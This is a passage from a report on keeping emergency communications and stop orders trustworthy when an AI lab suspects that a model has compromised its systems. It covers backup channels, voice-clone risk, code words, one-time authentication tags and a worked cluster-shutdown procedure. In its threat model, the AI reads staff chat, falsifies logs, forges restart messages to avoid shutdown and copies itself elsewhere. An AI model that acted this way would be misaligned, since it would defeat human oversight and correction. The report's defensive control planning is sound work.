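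For each assistant, a lab should therefore record which model it runs on, where that model runs, what it can read and write, and who can switch it off. If an administrator can disable the assistant only by signing in through the identity provider, the lab may be unable to switch it off when it most needs to. The lab also needs a separate rule for calls, because one guest's note-taking assistant records everyone on the call. It should check phones too, since many now have AI features that summarise notifications or transcribe calls.

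Responders lose almost nothing by keeping AI assistants off an emergency channel, because they will use the channel for only a few hours a year. They would lose much more by removing assistants from everyday work, and an unproven suspicion rarely justifies doing that.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Shared dependencies matter much more than people tend to expect. Suppose a lab has three channels and an adversary has a 10 percent chance of compromising each. If the channels are independent, the chance of the adversary compromising all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

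Now suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared identity provider. There is an 8 percent chance that the adversary controls it and, through it, every channel. Each channel still has a 10 percent chance of compromise, so anyone who assessed the channels one at a time would see no difference. Let *c* be the probability that the shared cause occurs, and *q* the probability that a given channel falls for its own reasons when it does not. The chance of losing all three is then:

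*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*³

With *c* at 0.08, *q* must be about 0.022 for each channel's total to be 10 percent. The second term is then roughly 0.00001, which is negligible, so the lab loses all three channels about 8 percent of the time, 80 times as often as in the independent case. Losing several channels at once because they all depend on one thing is called a common-cause failure.

Adding a fourth channel with the same login leaves the chance of losing every channel at about 8 percent. Replacing one of the three with a channel that does not use the identity provider lowers it to 0.8 percent. Even a replacement with a 30 percent chance of compromise would lower it to 2.4 percent. If a shared cause accounted for just 1 point of each channel's 10 percent chance of compromise, the chance of losing all three would be about 1.1 percent, eleven times what it would be if the channels were independent.

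These percentages are invented, and no lab could measure its own with much confidence. The comparison is still a good guide to spending, because it suggests that a mediocre separate channel is a better purchase than another excellent channel that shares the login.

The formula gives the chance that responders have no private channel left. But sending a plan over more channels makes it harder to keep secret, since an adversary needs only one copy. If the lead sends the plan over three independent channels, each with a 10 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Responders should therefore agree on an order in which to use their channels, and send sensitive messages over one at a time. Responders can also connect separate channels by accident. If the lead posts the link to a backup call in the company chat, anyone reading the chat can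 join the call.

### Encryption needs a clean device

Encrypted messaging is the obvious first backup. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the messaging company and the carriers can't read it. An adversary would therefore gain much less from controlling the hosting cloud or Carrier X in the lab's trace, although it could still block messages and may be able to see who is talking to whom.

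Encryption does not protect the endpoints, because each phone must hold the message as ordinary text for someone to write or read it. A laptop linked to the same messaging account adds another endpoint, and a cloud backup can add another copy. If one member of a group of twenty reads the messages on a compromised work laptop, the adversary has the whole conversation. The Australian centre similarly advises infrastructure operators who use links over a carrier's network to encrypt on a dedicated device and not rely on the encryption built into the industrial equipment.

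The equivalent for a lab is a phone that has never been connected to the lab's systems. Someone buys it for this purpose, sets it up with a new account and keeps its AI features off. Nobody signs it into company email, links it to a laptop or enrols it in the management software. The phone also needs regular charging and security updates, which it will miss if it is left in a drawer. The Australian centre warns that isolated industrial systems fall behind on updates in the same way.

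The app has its own dependencies. An Amazon outage on October 20, 2025 disrupted Signal, a popular encrypted messenger that uses Amazon's cloud. A lab that rents computing from Amazon might urgently need to reach Amazon during such an outage.

### A PACE plan for a lab

Emergency services and armed forces organise their backups in a PACE plan, an ordered list of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency channels. CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023) gives five tests. Both ends must have enough working equipment and trained people. Setting up a backup must not disrupt other emergency work. Each channel must be able to carry what the job requires, and must not rely on the method that has just failed. The plan must state every channel and what triggers its use. CISA's example of a bad plan lists email, Facebook and texting as three levels,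 although all three use one phone's mobile data.

Later levels normally use simpler technology, carry less information and take longer. PNNL's *Interdependencies*, a leaflet from a US national laboratory, gives email as an example of a primary channel, mobile phones and texts as alternate channels, satellite phones and radios as contingency channels, and runners with pen and paper as an emergency channel. The delay figures in this comparison are rough and assume that the equipment is ready and someone is there to receive the message.

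| Channel | What it depends on | Capacity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messaging on clean phones | The phones, the app's servers, a carrier or Wi-Fi | Text, files and group calls | Seconds |
| Satellite phone | Handset, satellite operator, clear view of the sky; a telephone carrier if the other end is an ordinary number | One conversation or short texts | Minutes, if the user must go outdoors |
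| High-frequency radio | Radios, aerials, trained operators and suitable atmospheric conditions | One speaker at a time, or slow data | Minutes to an hour |
| Landline | Telephone carrier and local line; often the office internet and its power | One conversation or a conference call | Seconds |
| Courier | A trusted person, transport and a known address | Many documents, but no discussion | Under an hour in a city, up to a day or more between cities |
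| Meeting in person | People within travelling distance and a room without devices | Full discussion and documents | Half an hour to a day |

Many office "landlines" now run over the same internet connection as the chat, so they are less separate than they look. High-frequency radio can cross continents without a telephone company, but others can listen in if it is unencrypted, and few labs employ anyone who can operate it. It suits telecoms operators and governments better, and they also have priority telephone and radio services. Couriers should carry paper where possible, since a memory stick could bring malicious software onto a clean computer.

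For the lab in the example, a workable plan might use company chat and video calls as the primary channel. The alternate would be encrypted messaging on clean phones, kept within reach of on-call responders and the executives who can approve a shutdown. Half the phones would use Carrier X and half a competitor. The contingency would be satellite phones at the lab and at the homes of two decision makers, with the number of the cloud provider's operations centre printed on each. Calls to the provider would still pass through a public telephone network at the far end, but they would avoid the lab's own devices, logins and carrier. The emergency method would be for responders to meet at a prearranged place near the office and send someone to the provider with written instructions.

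The triggers for switching channels need more thought than the equipment. Under CISA's guide, users move to the next level after confirming that the current one has failed. That works for a storm or a power cut, but a compromised chat may never fail. The lab should therefore also let anyone on call move the team, without proof or approval, if they suspect that an AI system can reach the chat, the identity provider or a responder's device. The team should skip any level that shares the suspected component. If they suspect the messaging app, for example, they go straight to the satellite phones. The rule for ordinary failures can be simpler, such as moving on when nobody has acknowledged an urgent message within ten minutes.

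Messages on slower channels also need more care. CISA notes that people normally settle an unclear email with a quick call, but on a slow channel every request for clarification delays action. It suggests forms that require the sender to include everything the first time. The lab's form for cutting off a cluster might ask for the identification number, the exact action, the deadline and the approver's name, and the recipient would read it all back.

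Four levels may be more than a small lab can maintain. CISA accepts that some organisations lack the resources, and that their emergency level may mean having no communications at all. Two levels that people have practised are probably more useful than four that are only written down, provided that the second shares nothing with the first. Open Security Architecture's *SC-47 Alternate Communications Paths*, in its copy of the NIST control, describes alternative decision makers. These are useful too, because a working satellite phone does not help if the only person who can approve the shutdown is on a plane and cannot be reached.

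### The Signal group chat

Private channels for small groups have their own dangers, such as someone adding the wrong person. In March 2025, senior US officials used a Signal group to discuss air strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, had been added by mistake from the account of Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser. Goldberg published a report on the chat on March 24. He had received the messages as a member of the group, without anyone breaking Signal's encryption.

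The Guardian later reported that a White House review had traced the mistake to Waltz's contact list, where a phone had saved Goldberg's number under the name of a government spokesman. An error in a contact list can therefore let a stranger into the group, but without the list, responders can't find each other.

The officials had also set messages to delete automatically, some after one week and others after four. US law generally requires federal officials who do business on an unofficial messaging account to copy the messages to an official one within 20 days. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in December 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending sensitive details of the strikes over an unapproved app. Some of the messages had already been deleted, so investigators had to rely on the version of the chat published by *The Atlantic*.

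This is a serious objection to keeping emergency channels at all. A lab's executives could use one to avoid scrutiny, and a hurried responder could add the wrong person as easily as Waltz did. But these officials used Signal for sensitive planning even though they had secure government systems available. A lab can limit the emergency channel to incidents and scheduled tests, and decide beforehand what people may discuss on it. Governments also need a rule that classified material stays on approved systems, even during an emergency.

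The lab can largely keep wrong numbers out of the group by creating it in advance from a printed list, keeping no other contacts on the clean phones, and having a second person check any new number with its owner before it is added. Responders should look through the member list at the start of each incident, and if they find a number that nobody recognises, abandon the group and start another. They will still need a way to check that the person using a familiar number is its owner.

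Record-keeping is harder, because messages may be safest during an incident if they exist only on the two phones. Automatic archiving can weaken the protection the channel is meant to provide. In spring 2025, a news photograph showed Waltz using TeleMessage, a modified version of Signal that saves copies for official records. Within days, 404 Media reported that a hacker had stolen some TeleMessage customers' archived messages. A lab could instead turn off automatic deletion, have one person keep a paper log of decisions, and export the messages to its official records systems once investigators have confirmed that those systems are clean. Until then, a thief could read more messages on a stolen phone, so the phones need strong passcodes, and responders should delete the messages from them after checking the exported copy.

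## How can responders verify people and orders?

A private channel keeps outsiders from hearing a conversation, but the lead still has to know who is on the other end. Until a few years ago, most people would have relied on recognising a voice or a face. Software can now imitate both well enough that responders need other methods.

### Cloned voices and faked video

A voice clone is artificial speech that copies a person's voice, often from a short recording. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

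In *VIPBench*, a much larger test published in November 2026, Tang and Groh (2026) played 1,290 listeners pairs of recordings of 100 public figures and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Listeners matched a clone to its owner in 59 percent of responses, only ten points below the 69 percent for two genuine recordings of one person. They mistook two different people for the same person in 26 percent of responses. In nearly four-fifths of the trials, the listener couldn't name the speaker. Colleagues who know each other should do better at matching real recordings, but it is less clear that they would catch a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, most of which put detection of clones between 60 and 80 percent, and mentions one in which participants picked out the cloned voice of a professor they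 knew in only 37 percent of cases.

A cloud provider's night staff may also hang up on the real security lead, because people often mistake real voices for fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 volunteers who played an online listening game with clips from 138 voice systems. The volunteers spotted 71.2 percent of the fakes, about the same as in a similar study in 2021, but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial systems. They accepted just 64.1 percent of the real recordings, down from 72.7 percent in 2021. Half the clips were fake, which would make anyone suspicious, but the same was true in the earlier study.

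Practice helps a little. Volunteers who had played more than 15 rounds of the game scored 71 percent overall, against 67 percent in the first five rounds, and then stopped improving. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training did not improve listeners' ability to tell fake speech from real. Most of these experiments use neutral sentences. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used scam calls, some of them urgent in tone, and their 22 participants got only 37.5 percent right. The sample is too small to establish a rate, and the voices were generic, but an emergency call will sound more like those clips than like a neutral sentence.

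Video is no safer. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), student volunteers watched muted five-second clips of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer. They correctly identified 76.0 percent of the real clips as real, but only 52.6 percent of the clips made with recent video generators as fake. They caught about 25 percent of the clips from the most convincing generator, roughly the same rate at which they called real clips fake. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) found that viewers caught 72 percent of deepfakes, but they were just as confident about fakes as about real videos, so their confidence didn't help them judge when to double-check.

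Detection software does better on voices, for now. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5 percent of the time, but such tools often fail on voice systems they weren't trained on. The nine video detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested had the same problem. On a scale where guessing scores 50, the best detector scored 89.9 on an older set of fakes but 69.7 on the newer set.

All these experiments used recordings, but an impostor on a live call also has to hold a conversation. Hesitating over a question about last week's meeting might expose an impostor, but an AI system that has read the company chat would know about the meeting.

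### The Arup call and the Rubio messages

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. Police said everyone else on the call was fake, made from video and audio that the fraudsters had found online (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put the suspicion aside and sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers. The fraud was discovered when the employee raised the matter with headquarters.

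Dezeen repeats the police's explanation that the employee felt reassured because the others looked and sounded like people he recognised. One group of fraudsters supplied all the familiar faces, so treating them as independent confirmations is the same mistake as counting three channels that share a login as separate. The employee could have checked by calling headquarters before the first transfer, which would have taken a few minutes.

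The second case involved Signal, an app that many responders would choose as a backup. In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and left messages in an AI-generated voice. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) quotes a State Department cable that lists three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress among the recipients. The department thought the impostor probably wanted to manipulate them. Signal's encryption did not prevent the impersonation, because it does not verify that an account belongs to the person named on it. Leaving voicemail also meant that the impostor did not have to answer questions. Fortune (2025) reports that the cable warning all embassies and consulates was dated July 3, about two weeks after the messages.

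### Call-backs, code words and printed tables

The simplest defence is a call-back, which exposed the Arup fraud. The person who receives a request ends the conversation, finds the supposed sender's number in a list made beforehand, and calls it, ignoring the number displayed and any number the caller offers. To get past this check, an impostor has to control the real person's telephone line or handset, which is much harder than copying a voice.

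An adversary could still defeat a call-back. One inside the telephone company might redirect the call, and one that can edit the contact list can substitute its own number. Printed contact lists prevent the substitution. To guard against redirection, the two sides can use a number on a different carrier or add a secret that the adversary doesn't have.

A code word is such a secret. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and partially sighted people, describes a family that agreed on code words after fraudsters used AI voices to fake emergency calls to older people they knew. A family can use one word for years because fraudsters rarely listen to its calls. If an AI system may be on the line, responders have to assume that a word is compromised once somebody has spoken it. They need a list of words, each used only once, and they should never type the list into a computer.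 An ordinary-sounding word that means the speaker is under duress is also worth having.

Printed tables do the same job more systematically. The lab and the provider each keep a copy of a sheet with, say, 200 numbered cells, each holding four random characters. When the lead calls, the provider's duty officer picks an unused cell and asks for its contents. The lead reads them out and both cross off the cell. If each character can be any of 32 letters and digits, there are 32⁴, or 1,048,576, possible answers, so a guess has about one chance in a million of being right, even if the caller has listened to a hundred earlier calls.

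An impostor with a photograph of the sheet could pass the challenge. An impostor without one could call the provider, hear the challenge, put it to the real lead while posing as the provider, and then repeat the lead's answer. The lead can prevent this second attack by answering challenges only on calls the lead has placed to a printed number. The answer also verifies only who is speaking, so the table offers no protection if an adversary can alter the order that follows, perhaps because the lead sends the details by text message.

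### Comparing a short string

Encrypted calling apps can show both people a few characters and ask them to check that the characters match. This check detects an adversary intercepting the call.

Before an encrypted call, each phone generates a secret number and sends the other a public value derived from it. Each phone then combines its own secret with the other's public value to compute the same encryption key. An interceptor who controls the network can substitute its own public values and set up one encrypted call with the lead and another with the provider. Both people see a padlock while the interceptor listens and alters the conversation. To detect this, each phone computes a short authentication string from the public values it sent and received. Without an interceptor, both phones have the same pair of values and show the same string. If an interceptor has substituted its own values,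 the pairs differ and the strings match only by chance.

The interceptor's chance of success depends on the length of the string. A string of 20 bits, each a one or a zero, has 2²⁰ possible values, so the interceptor has one chance in 1,048,576. It can be written as four characters from the 32-character alphabet. *ZRTP* (Zimmermann, 2011), a standard for encrypted internet calls, gives the example of 16 bits, which leaves one chance in 65,536.

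These odds hold only if the interceptor gets a single guess. If the phones simply exchanged public values, the interceptor could wait until it had seen both, then try its own substitutes until it found two that led to the same string. With 1,024 candidates for each side, which a computer can generate and compare almost instantly, it would have 1,048,576 pairs and a 63 percent chance that at least one matched.

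Commitment closes this loophole. It works like a sealed envelope:

1. The lead's phone chooses its public value but sends only a hash of it, a fixed-length digest. Nobody can recover the value from the hash or find another value that fits it.
2. The provider's phone replies with its own public value.
3. The lead's phone reveals its value, and the provider's phone checks it against the hash.
4. Both phones compute the string, and the two people compare it.

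An interceptor must now commit to the value it will give the provider before it sees the provider's value, and must give the lead a value before it sees the lead's. It can't change either value once it has enough information to calculate the strings.

Vaudenay proved in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* that one attack on a protocol of this kind succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 2ᵏ, where *k* is the number of bits in the string, and that repeated attempts raise this probability. If the string travels by a weak route such as voicemail, where an adversary can hold messages back and replay them, the bound on that probability grows with the product of the number of sessions on each side. With a hundred sessions on each side, an attack on a 20-bit string would have roughly a 1 percent chance of success. People should therefore compare strings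 live and should not keep redialling after a mismatch. *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (2017) found that users mistakenly rejected matching codes up to about 20 percent of the time, so reading the same string aloud a second time is fine. If it still differs, they should abandon the channel.

The weak point today is reading the string aloud. Zimmermann argued in 2011 that an interceptor would struggle to insert a false string in the right voice at the right moment, since they couldn't know when or how the speakers would bring it up. Voice cloning has made that argument obsolete. *VOICE-ZEUS* (2023) showed that an attacker could fake a meeting host's voice announcing a security code. Zimmermann also wrote that two people needn't know each other's voices, because they only had to notice whether the voice reading the string differed from the one in the rest of the call.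 That comparison doesn't help if an AI system is speaking the whole time.

A matching string shows that nobody is intercepting the connection between the two devices, but not who is holding the other one. Responders can address this by comparing strings face to face when the clean phones are first set up, before any emergency. Phones that follow Zimmermann's standard keep a secret from each call for use in the next, so an interceptor who was absent from the first call can't join a later one without triggering a warning. The method works better for pairs than for groups. On a conference call that runs through a central server, each participant has a separate encrypted link to the server, so the strings won't match even when nothing is wrong.

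Vaudenay's version can also authenticate a new public key over the telephone, and he suggested using it to restore secure contact after an intruder obtains people's old keys. A lab that has lost its identity provider would be in that position.

### A tag that computing power can't forge

A printed table identifies the speaker without protecting the order. Message authentication protects both by attaching a number, called a tag, that only somebody with a shared secret can work out. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the tags agree. *Equivocation-resistant multiparty digital signature for quantum networks* (2025) sets out the classic method, which the computer scientists Mark Wegman and Larry Carter devised around 1980. In a simple form of it, which *Authentication in Quantum Networks* (2026) also describes, the secret is a pair of random numbers, *a* and *b*,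 each smaller than a prime number *p*. Both sides write the message as a number *m*, also smaller than *p*, and the tag is:

*t* = (*a* × *m* + *b*) mod *p*

"Mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Suppose *p* is 101, the secret numbers are 58 and 21, and the message is 37. Then 58 × 37 + 21 is 2,167, which leaves a remainder of 46 when divided by 101. The lead sends 37 with the tag 46.

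A forger who intercepts this wants to change the message to 38. For every possible value of *a*, exactly one *b* would have produced the tag 46, so 101 pairs of secret numbers fit what the forger has seen, all equally likely. Because 101 is prime, each pair gives a different tag for message 38. The correct tag is 3, but the forger can only guess among the numbers from 0 to 100, with a 1 in 101 chance of success. A more powerful computer could list the possibilities faster but wouldn't improve those odds. *Demonstration of quantum-digital payments* (2023) gives the general chance for a perfect scheme as 1 divided by the number of possible tags, so using a prime just above a million would reduce it to about one in a million.

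The guarantee holds for only one message per key. If the lead used the same pair for both 37 and 38, an eavesdropper would see the tags 46 and 3. Because the messages differ by 1, the tags differ by *a*, so *a* is 3 − 46 = −43, or 58 mod 101. The eavesdropper can then calculate *b* and authenticate any message.

Ordinary message authentication codes, which protect most internet traffic, allow practically unlimited use of one key. Their security assumes that certain calculations are too hard to reverse. *Authentication in Quantum Networks* regards that as a modest assumption, and it probably is. For a lab, the better argument for one-time keys is that a person can use them with a sheet of paper and a pocket calculator, without trusting any computer that the suspect model may have reached. But somebody has to deliver matching sheets in person and guard both the lab's copy and the provider's,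 since anyone who has either can forge an order.

### Signing keys, second approvers and meetings

Hardware signing keys remove the need for a shared secret. The lead carries a small device containing a private key that never leaves it. The device uses the key and the exact text of an order to make a digital signature, which the provider checks with the matching public key. The public key needn't be secret. Changing even one digit of the order makes the check fail. Stealing the provider's records doesn't help a forger, but replacing the lead's public key in them would. This is a reason to keep a printed copy of the public key.

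The usual weakness is the computer the signing device is plugged into. A compromised laptop can display an order to stop one cluster while sending the device an order to stop another, and the lead will approve it in good faith. A device with its own screen helps if the lead reads it. Old signatures also remain valid, so each order needs a number and an expiry time. Otherwise, an adversary could replay last month's genuine stop order whenever it chose. Anyone who steals the device and its PIN can sign any order.

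Requiring two people to approve an order guards against theft, bribery and error, but only if the receiver authenticates each of them separately, on separate devices. If the lead calls the provider and reports that the executive agrees, the provider has the lead's approval and only an unverified report of the executive's. Two approvers who look at the same false dashboard will make the same mistake. The second also often signs because the first already has. Requiring two approvals also makes it easier for an adversary to block an order, because cutting off either approver is enough.

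Meeting in person defeats both voice cloning and interception. Vaudenay ranks it as the strongest channel he considers, because each side can see that the other is present, is listening and has understood. It takes time, and it works best among people who have met before. A stranger who arrives at the provider's gate with a letter from the lab needs identification and, preferably, someone inside who can vouch for them. Meeting in person doesn't protect against a colleague who is dishonest, under threat or misinformed.

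### Identity, authority and truth

Those last cases are easy to overlook because people tend to treat "verified" as a single property. A provider that receives an order from the security lead has to know whether the sender is really the security lead, whether the security lead may give that order, and whether what the security lead believes is true. Nearly every method above can confirm only the sender's identity.

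The American procedure for nuclear orders separates identity from authority unusually clearly. According to an outline by the Congressional Research Service, the president identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card, known as the "biscuit", that he carries at all times. The codes show only that the caller is the president. His authority comes from the office, and he needs nobody's agreement to use it. The secretary of defense may help confirm that the order came from the president but cannot veto it. So a second person in this procedure, unlike a second approver at a lab, may be there only to check identity.

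The order then goes out to the crews as a short coded message. Crew members compare its codes with sealed ones kept in a safe, and at least two people must agree that they match. This lets them confirm that the order is authentic, but they cannot judge whether it is wise.

The codes also do not protect the president from bad information. On November 9, 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected any missiles, and stood down within minutes. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system, and the codes would still have verified a presidential order to retaliate based on it.

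An AI system that controls a lab's logs could deceive an honest lead just as badly, and the lead would still pass a call-back, a code-word check and a meeting in person. Checking whether a claim is true requires evidence that reached the checker by another route, as it did from the radar stations. A cloud provider is well placed to get such evidence because its own network equipment measures how much traffic leaves a cluster. The provider can't see what the model is thinking or why the lab is worried, so its evidence will rarely be enough to confirm or refute the claim. But it may show that the cluster named in the order is idle while the one next to it is busy.

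### A stop order from start to finish

Suppose the lead decides at 2:10 a.m. to have the provider cut off the suspect cluster. The provider has already given each of the lab's clusters a four-digit emergency number and each action a two-digit code, and both companies have a printed sheet of one-time keys. The lead fills in this form by hand.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order number | 17, the next unused line on the key sheet |
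| From | Security lead |
| Cluster | 4812 |
| Action | 07: cut all network links, leave the power on and the storage untouched |
| Time and expiry | 02:10 UTC; void after 03:10 |
| To reverse | Resume order from two named approvers |
| Tag | 932870 |

The tag covers the cluster and the action, which together make the number 481207. Line 17 of the sheet gives *a* as 350219 and *b* as 604118, and the two companies have agreed on the prime 1,000,003. If anyone changes 4812 to 4813 in transit, the old tag will be wrong, and a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing the correct one.

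The lead calls the provider's operations centre on a clean phone, using the number on the printed card, and reads out the form. The duty officer then works through the checks. The times are estimates for people who have practised.

| Check | What it helps to establish | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Write the order down and read it back | Nobody has misheard | 2 minutes |
| Recalculate the tag and cross off line 17 | The sender has the key sheet, and the order is unchanged | 2 minutes |
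| Hang up and call the lead's recorded number | The sender also has the lead's phone | 2 minutes |
| Look up the lead on the list of authorised people | The lead may pause this cluster | 1 minute |
| Look at the cluster's traffic on the provider's own equipment | The lead's account is plausible | 3 minutes |
| Authenticate a second approver from the lab | The lab's management agrees | 5 to 15 minutes |

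Done one after another, these checks take 15 to 25 minutes, long enough for a capable system to move elsewhere. To decide which checks can wait, the provider has to compare the harm from refusing a genuine and justified order (*R*) with the harm from accepting a false or mistaken one (*A*). If *g* is the probability that the order is genuine and justified, obeying is better when *g* × *R* is greater than (1 − *g*) × *A*.

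For one cluster, *A* is mostly idle machines and some lost work, say $300,000, since the power stays on and the storage is intact. If the model is about to copy itself to other companies' servers, *R* could easily be a hundred times as much, or $30 million. Obeying is the better choice whenever *g* is above about 1 percent. If instead the order were to cut a regional link that also serves hospitals, and a mistake would do $100 million of harm, *g* would have to be above 77 percent to justify obeying. These figures are invented, but the contrast between them explains why it would be bad to have one rule for all stop orders.

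A threshold of 1 percent doesn't justify obeying every caller, because *g* depends on the provider's reputation. A provider known to cut off clusters on request will receive more false requests, perhaps including some from the system the lab is trying to stop. Instead of immediately obeying or refusing, the provider can run the first four checks, which take seven minutes and make an impostor unlikely. It could then reasonably cut the link and carry out the other two checks while the cluster is offline.

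The lead also needs to verify that the order was carried out. If an adversary has diverted the call, it may accept the order, report success and do nothing. The officer should therefore confirm the cut with a tag from line 18, which only the real provider can calculate, and the lead should check from outside the lab's network that the cluster no longer responds. As with any unreliable link, the officer won't know for certain that the confirmation arrived.

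Restarting the cluster deserves stricter checks than stopping it, because a wrongly approved restart may release the system for good, while a needless delay adds to the bill for idle machines. A model trying to keep running would benefit most from forging a message at 2:20 saying that the lead was mistaken and the link can come back up. The provider should therefore refuse any cancellation from the lead alone, however well authenticated, and wait for the two named approvers. By then there is time to ask them to come in person.

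## What can be borrowed from continuity-of-government communications?

The cloud provider needs approval from two named people at the lab before it restarts a cluster. If neither can be reached, someone else needs the authority to decide. Governments have planned for this problem since the early Cold War, when officials feared that a nuclear strike would kill the leadership and destroy the telephone lines at the same time. Their continuity-of-government arrangements are meant to keep essential functions running through a catastrophe. The planners mostly had bombs, storms and overloaded telephone exchanges in mind, so only some of their methods suit an adversary that leaves the equipment working and listens in.

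### The American requirements

The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), issued by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), contains the current US rules for executive branch departments and agencies. It requires each one to be ready to resume its essential functions within 12 hours of activating its continuity plan and to keep them going for at least 30 days. An agency can move its staff to an alternate site or use devolution, which means handing the work to other staff in a distant office. FEMA also encourages agencies to spread their work over several places in advance, so that fewer people have to move.

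Twelve hours is too long for an AI emergency. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got a working credential for the staff chat about five hours after running their first command on a server.

FEMA's rules for alternate sites only partly suit a lab. Wherever possible, a site must have power, telecoms and internet service separate from those of the main office, which is sound advice against any adversary. FEMA also wants the site to replicate the "systems and configurations that are used in everyday activities". This saves staff from learning new tools after a fire, but after an intrusion it could give them the same compromised login in a different building. A lab adopting these rules should therefore set up at least one site with different systems from the others.

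Succession plans transfer much better. Each agency must list, in order, at least three positions whose holders can take over from a leader, and write down what triggers the change and how people will learn of it. The list names positions rather than people, so it doesn't go out of date when somebody resigns. The largest agencies must include at least one successor who works far from the head of the agency.

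A successor also needs legal power to act, so FEMA requires written delegations of authority that state what the person may do, when the power begins and ends, and whether they may pass it on. Every listed successor trains for the role each year.

A lab's line of succession might start with the head of security, followed by the on-call incident manager and then an engineering director in another city. A written delegation of authority could let each of them halt any cluster for 24 hours but not restart one alone. The cloud provider would keep a printed copy so that its duty officer could check the authority of someone they didn't know without calling the lab.

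An adversary that can block messages can exploit succession, which is less of a concern in a flood. It can cut off the first person on the list so that the decision passes to someone less experienced or easier to deceive. It could also fake a succession by posing as a successor and claiming that the person in charge is unreachable. Limiting successors to steps that are easy to reverse reduces what an adversary can gain either way. The provider should also use its own lines to try to reach the people higher on the list before accepting that they are unavailable.

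FEMA requires agencies to follow a PACE plan for communications and suggests a mix of mobile phones, satellite phones, landlines and high-frequency radio. Its document leaves the detailed equipment list to a White House directive, D-16-1, which sets minimum capabilities for certain headquarters and alternate sites. Agencies must test their alert rosters every month and their main and backup communications every quarter. They must also hold a yearly exercise to check that leaders can command the organisation from another location.

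A lab could adopt this timetable almost unchanged, but it would need a different way to raise the alarm. FEMA's notification system reaches officials by email, phone call and text message. If an intruder controls those channels, the officials may never learn that they should move to the backup.

These rules bind only the government, but FEMA publishes a parallel guide, the Continuity Guidance Circular, for everyone else, including private companies, states, charities and schools (FEMA, 2024).

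### Changes since 2025

American continuity policy has been unsettled since early 2025. FEMA's 2024 directive is based on a presidential policy from 2016. President Biden signed a new policy on January 19, 2025, and two months later President Trump ordered a review of it. *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave the national security adviser 180 days to recommend what to keep, revise or scrap. The White House appears not to have published the result, and FEMA's directive still seems to be the latest available.

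The same order called for a resilience strategy within 90 days. The White House published it about a year late, as the *National Resilience Strategy* (2026). The strategy calls for command and coordination spread across the country's regions, linked by secure and reliable communications, and for better technology to warn the public. Both would help in an AI emergency. But the strategy treats AI only as a technology to build and use, and it calls on planners to set aside "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An official could easily class loss of control over AI as one of these.

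The White House also wants to replace "all-hazards" planning, in which one plan covers many kinds of emergency, with priorities based on measured risks. That may direct money more sensibly, since most disasters are storms and fires. But risk-based planning is a poor fit for an emergency whose cause nobody knows in the first hour. A general rule for reaching people when the network may be compromised works whether the source of the problem is a state, a criminal or an AI model.

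CISA, which runs most of the services a company could use, has shrunk. Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026) gives Congressman James Walkinshaw's figures of nearly 3,400 employees before the cuts and roughly 2,200 now. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that the agency needed 2,800. He insists that it has not missed a mission, but in November he could not say how many fully onboarded employees it had.

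The agency is trying to rebuild. In September its acting director said that about 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In October it began a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). But the administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate about 867 positions and shift some emergency communications work to state and local governments (Nextgov/FCW, April 2026, *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget*). Congress, which must approve the budget, narrowed similar cuts the year before.

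FEMA has also cut staff, and Congress's audit office found that it did so without considering the effect on future disasters (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*). These staff losses don't prove that a priority call will fail, because the telephone companies' equipment handles the call. Enrolment, advice and joint exercises depend much more on government staff, so a lab that wants any of them should ask well before it needs them.

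### Priority on the public networks

After a disaster, so many people call at once that most calls fail. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service, or GETS, gives selected callers priority on landline networks. The caller dials an access number and enters a PIN from a card, and the telephone companies' equipment marks the call as a priority. If every circuit is busy, the call waits for the next free one ahead of ordinary calls, or takes another route. The Wireless Priority Service, or WPS, does the same on mobile networks, where the bottleneck is often the radio link between the phone and the mast. The Texas Department of Public Safety puts the completion rate for WPS calls at 98 percent.

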